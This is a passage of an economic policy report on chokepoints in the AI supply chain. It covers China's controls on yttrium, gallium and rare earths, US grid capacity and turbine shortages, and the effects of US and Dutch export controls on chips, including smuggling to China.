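| 0.1% | 1.1% | 12.4% |
| 10% | 110% | 1,240% |

Chips belong near the top of the table. Japan imported about 980 tonnes of yttrium oxide for all uses in the first nine months of 2025. At the current European price, that much would cost about $1.1 billion, less than 1 per cent of what TSMC earned in the first nine months of 2026. A company that makes coating powder belongs near the bottom, because yttrium is a large part of what it sells. A price rise that a chipmaker would barely notice can bankrupt a supplier with fixed-price contracts. The chipmaker then lacks an input even though the mineral is still on sale.

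When a mineral is unavailable, its small share of costs doesn't limit the damage. An etching machine without its coating contaminates wafers, even if the coating costs little. Reuters reported in May that a large American company with civilian and military businesses was losing hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue a month because it could not get Chinese licences for rare earths.

Chipmakers should cope well with partial cuts in yttrium supply. If supply falls by 70 per cent and the price rises, makers of ceramics and phosphors stop buying before chipmakers do, because yttrium is a much smaller share of a chip's cost than of their products' cost. The chip industry could then buy all it needed as long as it accounted for less than 30 per cent of normal demand. This assumes that supply goes to the highest bidder, but coating companies rationed by favouring established customers and not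 by price alone.

Licensing is a more serious problem for the chip industry than high prices. Chipmakers can outbid other buyers for scarce yttrium, but that doesn't help if officials refuse to license its export to them. The suspended October rules would have allowed officials to single out chipmakers in this way, by giving advanced chips a separate review. If China restores the rules, a chipmaker could lose its supply while ceramics companies kept theirs. How quickly such a cut would reach AI developers depends on stocks along the whole supply chain.

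### Profit, leverage or industry?

Gallium sales are too small for profit to explain the controls, even at today's prices abroad. At twelve times the 2025 Chinese price of roughly $250 a kilogram, the world's annual output would be worth $2.7 billion, which TSMC earns in less than six days. The true figure is much lower, because Chinese buyers use much of it and pay the Chinese price.

The same is true of yttrium. The 887 tonnes that China sent to Japan in the first nine months of 2025 were worth about $8 million at $9 a kilogram. The 18 tonnes it sent in 2026 were worth about $21 million at $1,150 a kilogram. Cutting supply may have more than doubled the revenue, as theory predicts when demand is inelastic, but a gain of $13 million is trivial for a state, and traders who held stock outside China probably collected much of the higher price.

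A desire for leverage explains the timing of China's controls much better than a desire for profit. China banned gallium sales to the United States the day after Washington tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking tools in December 2024. It announced the October 2025 rules days before a planned meeting between Xi and Trump. In the deal that followed, China suspended those rules, and the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. China also tightened controls on exports to Japan after the Japanese prime minister commented on a possible emergency over Taiwan. A seller interested only in money would have had no reason to treat countries differently over these political disputes.

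The short extensions also make sense as leverage, because a two-month suspension keeps the threat in place during negotiations. When American officials raised rare earths again in a trade call on 6 November, the Chinese side brought up recent American restrictions on China, Guancha reports. China's own explanation is different. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, says the controls serve national security and help prevent international instability. The ban on sales to the US military survived the truce, which supports the security explanation, but national security cannot explain why the civilian ban came and went with trade talks.

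China also has an industrial motive. Wu cites an analysis in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei suggesting that China restricts raw materials but keeps exporting finished goods to make foreign companies more dependent on it. Japanese carmakers are reportedly considering using more Chinese motors and magnets. Cao's *Importing raw materials, exporting value* (2026) describes a similar shift in tungsten, from selling raw material to selling more valuable products. This motive could explain why China kept the April 2025 controls after the truce, although the controls also preserve its leverage. China tried this industrial strategy with rare earths after 2010, but it brought few visible gains to Chinese manufacturers.

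### From ore to refinery

Akimitsu calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each stage of production, counting countries as suppliers.

| Mineral | Ore in the ground | Mining | Refining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |
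| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | not available | not available |

China has about half of the world's rare-earth reserves and about a third of its graphite reserves, but it does around nine tenths of the refining for both. It has almost no cobalt ore. Akimitsu concludes that companies and governments built this concentration, so other countries can build their own capacity. Reserves count only ore that is profitable to extract, so they grow when prices rise. By raising prices, China's restrictions make more foreign ore worth mining.

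The conclusion is right about geology but barely accounts for the time needed to start production. Akimitsu puts the wait from discovering a deposit to first production at a decade or more, and construction at a known deposit takes four to five years. A refinery then has to compete with Chinese plants that have decades of experience. The position is worst for the heavy rare earths, which include yttrium, dysprosium and terbium. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99 per cent of the capacity to separate them, and refiners send ore from Myanmar and elsewhere to China for processing.

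A little new capacity outside China would nevertheless reduce its leverage a great deal. In Clayton and his co-authors' model, a cut-off would make an input ten times as expensive if China supplied 99 per cent of it, but only about three times as expensive if China supplied 90 per cent. The US Geological Survey estimates that the ore mined in 2025 contained 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of yttrium oxide. The nine-point difference in China's share would therefore be 900 to 1,350 tonnes, roughly what Japan used to import in a year.

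### Gallium is the easiest to replace

Gallium is a by-product of bauxite, so producing more of it requires no new mine. Plants that make alumina, the intermediate product in aluminium smelting, can recover gallium by adding equipment to their existing process. Western refiners make about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites a peer-reviewed assessment that existing bauxite and zinc streams could supply five times as much gallium as producers made at the time.

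Since the 2023 controls, companies have announced projects to recover gallium in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. The obstacle is the price of gallium once they open. Cheap Chinese gallium drove earlier producers out of the market, and China could lower the price again by lifting its controls.

### Rare earths and tungsten take longer

American output of the two most widely used rare earths has more than tripled since January 2025, but it meets only 42 per cent of American demand. *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi* (Gleason, 2026) cites a forecast that in five years the country will still import nearly a quarter of what it needs. Those two metals go mostly into ordinary magnets, while supplies of yttrium have barely begun to recover.

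| Company | Where it will refine | Progress on yttrium |
|---|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth | Colorado | Demonstration plant delivered its first yttrium oxide in November 2026 |
| Lynas | Malaysia | Its Japanese partner Sojitz expects more supply from late 2027 at the earliest; Lynas plans production in 2028 |
| Solvay | France | Has agreed to buy raw material from Brazil, with shipments from 2028 |
| Shin-Etsu | Fukui, Japan | Plans to spend at least 35 billion yen on a plant for 16 rare earths |

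Japan's earlier investment in Lynas has given it a supply of two heavy rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, which Sojitz began importing from Malaysia in October 2025. That was about 14 years after Japan started working with Lynas.

New tungsten mines outside China can leave the chokepoint in place. The Sangdong mine in South Korea began trial production on 23 September 2026, and two other foreign projects are close to starting, but Shanghai Metals Market's *One Market, Two Prices* finds that smelters outside China cannot keep up with the extra ore. Users have little room to switch, because substitutes only reduce the amount of tungsten a product needs. Rare-earth magnets are also hard to replace, since the best rare-earth-free magnets are about a tenth as strong. Akimitsu therefore treats tungsten and rare-earth processing as the two cases that other countries cannot quickly engineer around.

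### Stockpiles and guaranteed prices

For these cases Akimitsu recommends strategic stockpiles. A stockpile lasts for

stock ÷ (use − remaining supply)

Japan's yttrium imports fell by 70 per cent. With a drop that large, a three-month stockpile would last a little over four months, and a one-year stockpile about 17 months. Japan keeps the size of its reserves secret. In October its economy minister denied a Financial Times report that yttrium could run short within months.

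A stockpile is cheap only if it is bought before a restriction. A year of yttrium at Japan's former import level would have cost about $12 million at $9 a kilogram, but it would cost about $1.5 billion at the European price, and buying that much would push the price up further.

New refineries need help with the risk that prices will fall before they open. Suppose a plant outside China needs $40 a kilogram for its yttrium oxide to break even. Today's price is many times that, but the plant will take years to build, and if China has lifted its controls by then, the price may be back near $9. A lender will therefore ignore today's price. S&P Global quotes Greeshma Gadikota of Columbia University, who expects that some rare-earth projects could become uneconomic if China lifted its restrictions. China can thus discourage competitors by relaxing its controls, and each short suspension leaves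 investors unsure which price they will face.

A price guarantee removes that uncertainty. If a government promised the plant $40 a kilogram for 1,000 tonnes a year and the market price fell to $9, the government would pay $31 million a year. That is small compared with the monthly losses of the one American company that could not get licences. If the price stayed above $40, the guarantee would cost nothing.

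The US Department of Defense has given MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, a ten-year guarantee of this kind. It sets a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main ingredient of strong magnets. MP recorded $8.1 million of income from it in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). At a market price $10 below the minimum, that would cover 810 tonnes. The guarantee has been inexpensive so far, but it covers a light rare-earth product and does not directly support yttrium supply.

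The same article cites an analysis by Paul Wong and Jacob White of the investment firm Sprott, who expect the yttrium price gap to narrow but think a much smaller premium could still make Western projects viable. Buyers may not pay this premium, because each would gain by letting others finance the new refinery while it goes back to cheaper Chinese material. Long contracts with a minimum price would bind them, and Lynas has secured minimum prices too.

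## Can energy suppliers hold back AI?

Energy suppliers can delay individual data centres for years, but none of them has much to gain by slowing AI as a whole. Thousands of companies generate electricity, and AI developers would pay several times today's price rather than go without electricity. Paying more does less to get them a grid connection, a gas turbine or a planning permit by a particular date.

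### Demand and the queue

In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024 but still under 3 per cent of the world's electricity. Their share is larger in the United States, where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated it at 4.4 per cent in 2023 and expected it to reach between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028.

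PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington DC, including the dense cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi et al., 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, gives PJM's latest forecast, in which peak summer demand rises from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030 and 222 in 2036, largely because of data centres.

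Some of this demand may never appear, because a developer can ask several utilities to supply the same data centre. AEP Ohio had requests for about 30 gigawatts in July 2025, when its regulator ruled that new data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. The requests then fell to about 13 gigawatts.

PJM has opened a temporary fast track that lets some new power plants skip the long connection queue, but it will accept at most ten projects.

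### What power adds to the cost of AI

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that a rack of 72 Nvidia accelerators costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land and building, and $190,000 a year to run. Electricity accounts for $105,000 of the running cost, or 17 cents for each hour that one accelerator works, so doubling the price of power would add another 17 cents.

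| | Per accelerator-hour | Increase if the power price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's cost, spread over five years | $1.73 | 9.6% |
| Owner's cost, spread over three years | $2.68 | 6.2% |
| CoreWeave's rental price, October 2025 | $10.50 | 1.6% |

The owner's costs in the table leave out interest and assume that the building wears out as fast as the chips. If the building lasts 20 years and the chips last five, electricity's share of the costs is about 12 per cent.

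The price of wholesale power in PJM has already risen from $55.52 a megawatt-hour in 2024 to an average of about $101 in the year to June 2026, based on monthly figures in the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuse. A rise of that size in a data centre's whole power bill would add about 14 cents to the cost of an accelerator-hour.

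At CoreWeave's listed price, the owner of a finished data centre would do better to keep running than to shut down until power cost about 62 times as much. Customers on long contracts pay less, but even at a fifth of that rent, power could cost nearly 12 times as much before shutting down made sense. Electricity is therefore close to the earlier example of an input that has no substitute and makes up a tenth of the product's cost, so a single owner of all the power could charge a great deal for it.

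A late connection costs developers far more than expensive power. At the listed rent, leaving a rack idle for a year loses about $6.4 million, which is more than the rack cost to install. Developers can avoid part of that loss by ordering chips later or putting them in another building, but they will still pay heavily for an earlier connection.

### Can power plants raise the price?

Electricity has many producers, but Lahvis and colleagues quote the Stanford economist Frank Wolak, who found it hard to imagine an industry more prone to market power. Supply must match demand at every instant, storage is expensive, and crowded power lines can leave a town dependent on a few nearby plants. Most consumers don't see the wholesale price, so they don't use less when it rises.

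PJM holds capacity auctions, in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. Every plant that PJM accepts receives the same price, on top of what it earns by selling electricity. The table combines prices from Lahvis and colleagues with data-centre demand from Monitoring Analytics. The estimates of prices without PJM's temporary cap come from OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*.

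| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | Estimated price without the cap | Data-centre demand in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no cap | not available |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | no cap | 7.9 GW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 12.0 GW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 17.1 GW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 21.5 GW |

These capacity prices matter little to AI developers. At $325 a megawatt-day, a one-gigawatt data centre pays about $119 million a year for capacity, or 0.2 per cent of what it costs to build. The prices matter more to other customers on the grid. Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion in charges to data centres.

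An owner of several plants can gain by keeping one out of the auction. An owner of 20 equal plants, for example, gains if withdrawing one raises the price by more than about 5 per cent. PJM uses a three-pivotal-supplier test to find owners that might be able to do this. The test checks whether the region could meet its needs without the company in question and the two largest others. The market has failed this test in nearly every auction since 2007, mainly because PJM buys only about as much capacity as it needs. Failure shows that owners could raise the price, so PJM limits the prices they may ask. It also requires most existing plants to take part.

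The rules did not require wind, solar and storage to take part until 2025, and Monitoring Analytics (2024) listed withholding by exempt plants among the flaws in the auction for 2025/26. Monitoring Analytics also estimated that a new way of rating plants' reliability added about $4.4 billion to that auction's revenue, according to Utility Dive. PJM made that change, so the extra revenue is not evidence that owners withheld supply.

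Monitoring Analytics judged the next two auctions uncompetitive as well. Its president, Joseph Bowring, said this was "in significant part as a result of forecast demand for data centers", according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*. His criticism is directed more at how the auctions treat data centres than at plant owners. The monitor found the separate market for electricity itself competitive. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) attributes about 7 per cent of the 2025 price increase in that market to market power and 58 per cent to fuel.

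The price cap has also removed much of the reason to withhold supply. When the price is at the cap, an owner that withdraws a plant loses that plant's income and earns no more from its others. Building a new plant would also do little to reduce an existing owner's income from its other plants. PJM estimated that the price would have been $555 without the cap, which suggests that one more plant would have left it at $325. However, a plant lasts for decades and could help end the shortage later.

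Yet suppliers are adding little new capacity. PJM (2026) reports that the July auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard, and that new plants and upgrades supplied only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts it bought. Construction costs are a large part of the reason. Lahvis and colleagues cite estimates of about $1,100 per kilowatt for a new gas plant in 2022 and as much as $3,000 now. At 10 per cent interest over 20 years, the owner needs about $129 a year per kilowatt to recover the old cost and $352 to recover the new one. The capacity auction pays about $119. The owner has to earn the rest by selling electricity, and the auction guarantees its price for only one year.

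Uncertain demand makes that guarantee look even weaker. PJM wants to buy the missing capacity in a special auction and charge the cost to data centres and other large customers. Bidding would open on 1 March 2027, according to *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026). But utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large customers. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites Jefferies analysts who think PJM may need only 630 megawatts instead of the original 6,800. A company that had started building in July to fill the whole gap might now have no buyer.

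### Turbines and transformers

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. At the end of 2025 GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts. It planned to make 20 gigawatts a year from the middle of 2026 and 24 by 2028, so its queue was about four years long. Meeting the growth in electricity demand that the US grid operator PJM expects by 2030 would alone take more than a year of GE Vernova's output.

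Turbine makers meet several of the conditions under which a supplier gains by selling less. Each maker's rivals are also fully booked, and a newcomer would need many years to match them. GE Vernova's planned 20 per cent expansion looks small beside a four-year queue. Customers also pay to reserve turbines, so they bear some of the risk of a slump in demand.

However, turbine makers have good reason to be cautious about expanding. They added capacity for a boom in American gas plants around 2000, and orders collapsed within a few years. In 2018 GE wrote down the value of its power business by about $22 billion. Reservations for single turbines don't guarantee the decades of orders that a new factory needs. But makers earn maintenance income from each turbine for years, which gives them a reason to sell more. Mitsubishi said in 2025 that it would double its capacity within two years. This would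 take orders from the other two makers, so it is hard to reconcile with joint restraint.

Transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and buildings, have more makers, yet buyers of large ones waited about two and a half years in 2025. A transformer is a tiny part of a data centre's cost, but the site cannot open without one. Makers in Europe, South Korea and the United States are adding factories, and none has a large enough share to stop the others from making up the shortfall if it held back supply.

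### Utilities and local refusals

A regulated utility usually earns a permitted return on the money it invests in its network. It therefore profits from connecting data centres, as long as they stay long enough to pay for the new lines, but its customers may not benefit. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 per cent in 2025, partly because of the capacity auctions. The $6.3 billion that Monitoring Analytics attributes to data centres is about $94 per person in PJM's territory, although businesses and the data centres themselves pay some of it.

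Residents who bear such costs, and who may also object to noise or water use, have reason to refuse a data centre whatever its owner offers for power. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project, and the developer went ahead with a redesigned version outside the city. One town's refusal usually delays a data centre and moves it elsewhere. Local refusals would slow AI only if many places refused at once, and no town can coordinate that.

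National rules can do more to hold back AI. Ireland's data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and for several years its grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections again, but new data centres must provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand.

### Trading energy for chips

The Gulf states have cheap gas, sunshine and money to invest, but they cannot send electricity to a data centre in Virginia. If they refused to power AI, developers would build elsewhere and pay slightly more. Cutting oil exports would hurt every importer while barely affecting data centres, which use little oil.

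Energy suppliers gain more from hosting data centres than from exporting the fuel. A one-gigawatt data centre supplied by an efficient gas plant uses fuel that would sell abroad for about $540 million a year at $10 per million British thermal units, before subtracting the cost of liquefying and shipping it. In return, the host gets a site with about $50 billion of equipment and a claim on some of its computing.

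The United Arab Emirates made this kind of bargain in May 2025, when it agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. The United States has the stronger position because it licenses the chips, and it approved them much more slowly than the Emirates could supply power. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading accelerators for the Emirati company G42, which would use less than a tenth of a gigawatt.

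The disruption around the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 affected a route that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas. American data centres, however, run largely on American fuel. In the PJM electricity market, the energy part of the wholesale price stayed between $40 and $48 a megawatt-hour in every month from March to June 2026, much the same as in the previous autumn.

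Taiwan is more exposed because it generates over 40 per cent of its electricity from imported gas, and before the disruption about a third of that gas came from Qatar, whose tankers have no alternative route. A long interruption could therefore affect AI developers through TSMC's fabs sooner than through their own power bills. TSMC's revenue rose in each of the first three quarters of 2026, which rules out a lengthy stoppage but is little evidence of its power costs.

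Cheap electricity does little to offset the risk of war for data centres in the Gulf. Paying half as much for power would save a site there about $52,500 a year on each $4.5 million rack, or 1.2 per cent of the rack's cost. A rise of little more than one percentage point in the yearly insurance rate would cancel that saving. Gulf governments can still attract data centres by offering land, finance and quick permits, which are worth more than cheap power to a developer in a hurry.

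### Building their own power

AI companies can also generate electricity on site. At $3,000 per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt gas plant costs $3 billion, or 6 per cent of the cost of the data centre it supplies. Adding 30 per cent spare capacity for breakdowns raises this to about 8 per cent. If the plant let the data centre open a year earlier, the earlier income would normally be worth far more than the plant costs.

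Every buyer of large turbines faces the same queue, so developers in a hurry use smaller turbines, gas engines and fuel cells from other makers. These often burn more fuel per unit of electricity, but developers can tolerate that because doubling the whole power bill adds only 17 cents to the cost of an accelerator-hour. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI ran its Memphis data centre partly on trailer-mounted turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. Residents objected to the pollution, but the county approved permanent permits for 15 turbines in 2025.

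Monitoring Analytics wants to make this the rule for large data centres, with a faster queue for those that bring their own new generation. PJM is also preparing a scheme called Connect and Manage, which would let large customers connect sooner if they agreed to cut their use when the grid is short of power. A data centre that switched off for 50 hours a year would lose 0.6 per cent of its computing time, and one with batteries or generators might lose none.

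On-site power plants make developers less dependent on utilities and capacity auctions, but they still need fuel. The US has too many gas producers for any one of them to gain by withholding supply. Pipelines are a tighter limit, because a site without one nearby has to wait for one to be built and for the places it crosses to approve it. Still, developers have more ways to get around a slow grid than a fully booked chip fab, and TSMC's C.C. Wei has said that customers find chips scarcer than power.

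## What have export controls on chips and tools achieved?

Export controls have left China with far fewer AI chips than its companies want and have helped keep its chipmakers years behind. They have done less to hold back Chinese AI models, partly because Chinese developers kept using American chips that they smuggled in or rented abroad. ASML, Nvidia and the memory makers all wanted to sell to China, so these controls are the clearest case of deliberate restriction in the AI supply chain.

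### From machines to cloud computing

| Date | Government | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Withheld the licence ASML needed to ship EUV machines to China |
| October 2022 | United States | Required licences for advanced AI chips and 11 types of American chipmaking tool |
| June and July 2023 | Netherlands and Japan | Required licences for ASML's best DUV machines and for 23 types of Japanese tool |
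| October 2023 | United States | Claimed control over some of ASML's less advanced DUV machines |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Took over the licensing of those machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more foreign-made tools |
| April to July 2025 | United States | Halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, then allowed them again |
| December 2025 | United States | Agreed to license the much more powerful H200 case by case |
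| November 2026 | United States | Required licences for chips that Chinese companies use remotely |

Making 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines takes several exposures per layer, which have to line up, so the Dutch and American governments based their export limits on alignment error. The Dutch first restricted machines with an error of 1.5 nanometres or less, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints* by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute. The Americans then extended the limit to 2.4 nanometres.

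American policy on finished chips has been less steady. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, which was designed to stay within the earlier limits, then reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Former officials complained to the commerce secretary that the reversal was "a strategic misstep" (Phenomenal World, 2025). The H200 decision went further. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States, which collected a 25 per cent tariff on them.

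By then China was doing much of the restricting. An American official told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them although it still had American approval (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

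Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

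The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had never enforced.

### What the sellers lost

The Dutch controls increased ASML's sales to China at first. Customers knew the rules were coming, and the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping restricted machines until January 2024. ASML shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. In 2024 Chinese customers still bought 70 per cent of its DUV immersion machines, which the controls partly cover.

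HBM followed the same pattern. Samsung sent an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, as the new control took effect. That is enough for about 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, the number in Huawei's Ascend 910C. Announcing a control long before enforcing it lets the target stockpile, and here it also gave sellers a burst of revenue.

Nvidia has lost more. It took a $4.5 billion charge because the H20 halt left it with stock and orders it could no longer use. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said total revenue would not suffer, because other customers were waiting for newer chips.

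In a shortage, a ban on one group of buyers mostly changes who gets the product. ASML and the memory makers can already sell all the EUV machines and HBM they make. The bans would cost these companies much more in a slump.

One of the main objections to export controls is that they shrink the market that pays for American research. An article in Lawfare makes this argument, citing Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls had cut the market value of US companies by more than $150 billion. That figure measures what investors expected to lose. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes to buyers elsewhere, the controls take little from its research budget.

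The companies lobbied in different ways. ASML and the Dutch government joined calls and negotiated with the Americans together. Samsung and SK Hynix, which run large memory plants in China, mainly wanted to keep supplying those plants with American tools, and now depend on annual licences to do so. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appealed directly to President Trump and helped broker the H200 arrangement. In April he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The head of the bureau that licenses exports also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

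### Did ASML give the Netherlands leverage?

The Netherlands controls the most important machine in chipmaking, yet it restricted ASML's sales largely because the United States wanted it to. Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials involved in the talks, and coded their answers to questions such as whether the Netherlands would have acted when it did without American pressure. Dylan chose ASML as a "most likely" case, reasoning that if a monopoly this strong gave its government little influence, weaker chokepoints should give less.

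Some evidence suggests influence. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, and Lam Research suffered most. American officials presented this as an upfront concession to win Dutch support. The Dutch controls appeared eight months later, and ASML kept shipping after that.

Dylan finds most of this unconvincing. The United States would not have restricted its own tools unless it expected that to hurt Chinese chipmaking anyway. The American and Dutch governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch controls in advance. The Dutch revoked the most generous licences soon after the Americans learned of them.

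The interviews also covered why the United States did not impose its own rules on ASML sooner. It could have used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology or software. Former officials said they had wanted to preserve the alliance, and some feared that allies would design American parts out of their products. No American interviewee mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

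ASML depends on American technology to make its EUV machines, which it builds under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, and another subsidiary in San Jose develops the tools that find defects in the finished pattern. The machines also contain chips designed by American companies. Without American parts and software, ASML could not build new machines or properly service the ones its customers own. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries to punish the United States, it would badly hurt American chip designers but put ASML's whole business at risk.

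Dylan concludes that a middle-sized country can use a chokepoint against a great power only if three conditions hold: the great power cannot replace the input, the great power would lose more than the smaller country if supply stopped, and the smaller country can survive retaliation. The Netherlands meets the first condition and fails the third, and it is doubtful whether it meets the second.

The study covers only one negotiation, which Dylan researched in a few weeks, and it depends on what former officials remember and choose to say. Several Americans now think they should have pushed harder, which may affect their memory of how much they worried at the time. The Dutch never threatened to withhold machines, so nobody knows how the Americans would have responded. The talks also took place before AI companies began to worry about a shortage of EUV machines, and Dutch influence may be greater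 now.

The "most likely" label is also open to doubt. ASML is very hard to replace, but it is unusually dependent on the United States, the country it would have to threaten. China's gallium refineries need no American parts, so the Dutch case is a poor guide to what China can do with them.

### Fewer and weaker chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that it will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million. Its best chip this year, the Ascend 950, is about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and a seventh as powerful as the current B300. That would give Huawei roughly 1/25 of the computing capacity Nvidia produces, and Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030.

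They attribute much of this to the controls on tools. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, so it cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC. But in August 2023 Huawei surprised analysts with a phone containing a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made on older DUV machines, reportedly with many defective chips on each wafer (Wilse-Samson, in *Chapter 4*).

China is also weak in memory. No Chinese company makes HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei now ships its own HBM without naming the maker.

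Export controls have kept Huawei far behind Nvidia, but Chinese output is still growing quickly. In mid-2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA reports a 2026 target of 600,000 for Huawei's Ascend 910C alone.

### Smuggling and renting

For years Nvidia denied that its restricted chips were reaching China. On 3 December 2026 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Nvidia sells to computer makers, which sell to data centres and dealers, so its chips may change hands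 several times before anyone uses them.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips to China, which it denies. Huang learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist 17 months later, in November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it. The commerce secretary is due to appear before the committee on 17 December.

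SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). If they were all H100s, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about 1.1 million chips. They would do as much work as 2.1 million Ascend 950s, which is more than Huawei will make this year. Newer Nvidia chips would do more work for the same power.

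Chinese developers also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which was legal. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), Moonshot's model Kimi K3 drew Washington's attention to the practice in the summer of 2026. The November rule is meant to end most of these rentals.

### The gap between models

Michael Parekh's *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) puts American models three to six months ahead of Chinese ones. Such a small gap seems hard to reconcile with a 25-fold difference in chip production, and critics take it as proof that the controls have failed.

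But Chinese developers did not depend on Huawei alone. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Parekh adds that Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones, which let them learn from the leaders at a fraction of the cost. The small gap is therefore better evidence that enforcement is weak than that chips are unimportant.

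A better test of the controls is starting now, because in November the American government and AI companies moved against smuggling, foreign rentals and the copying of model outputs at about the same time. Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months. If the lead doesn't grow over the next year or two even though the new measures hold, the case for controls will be much weaker.

### Buying time or building a rival?

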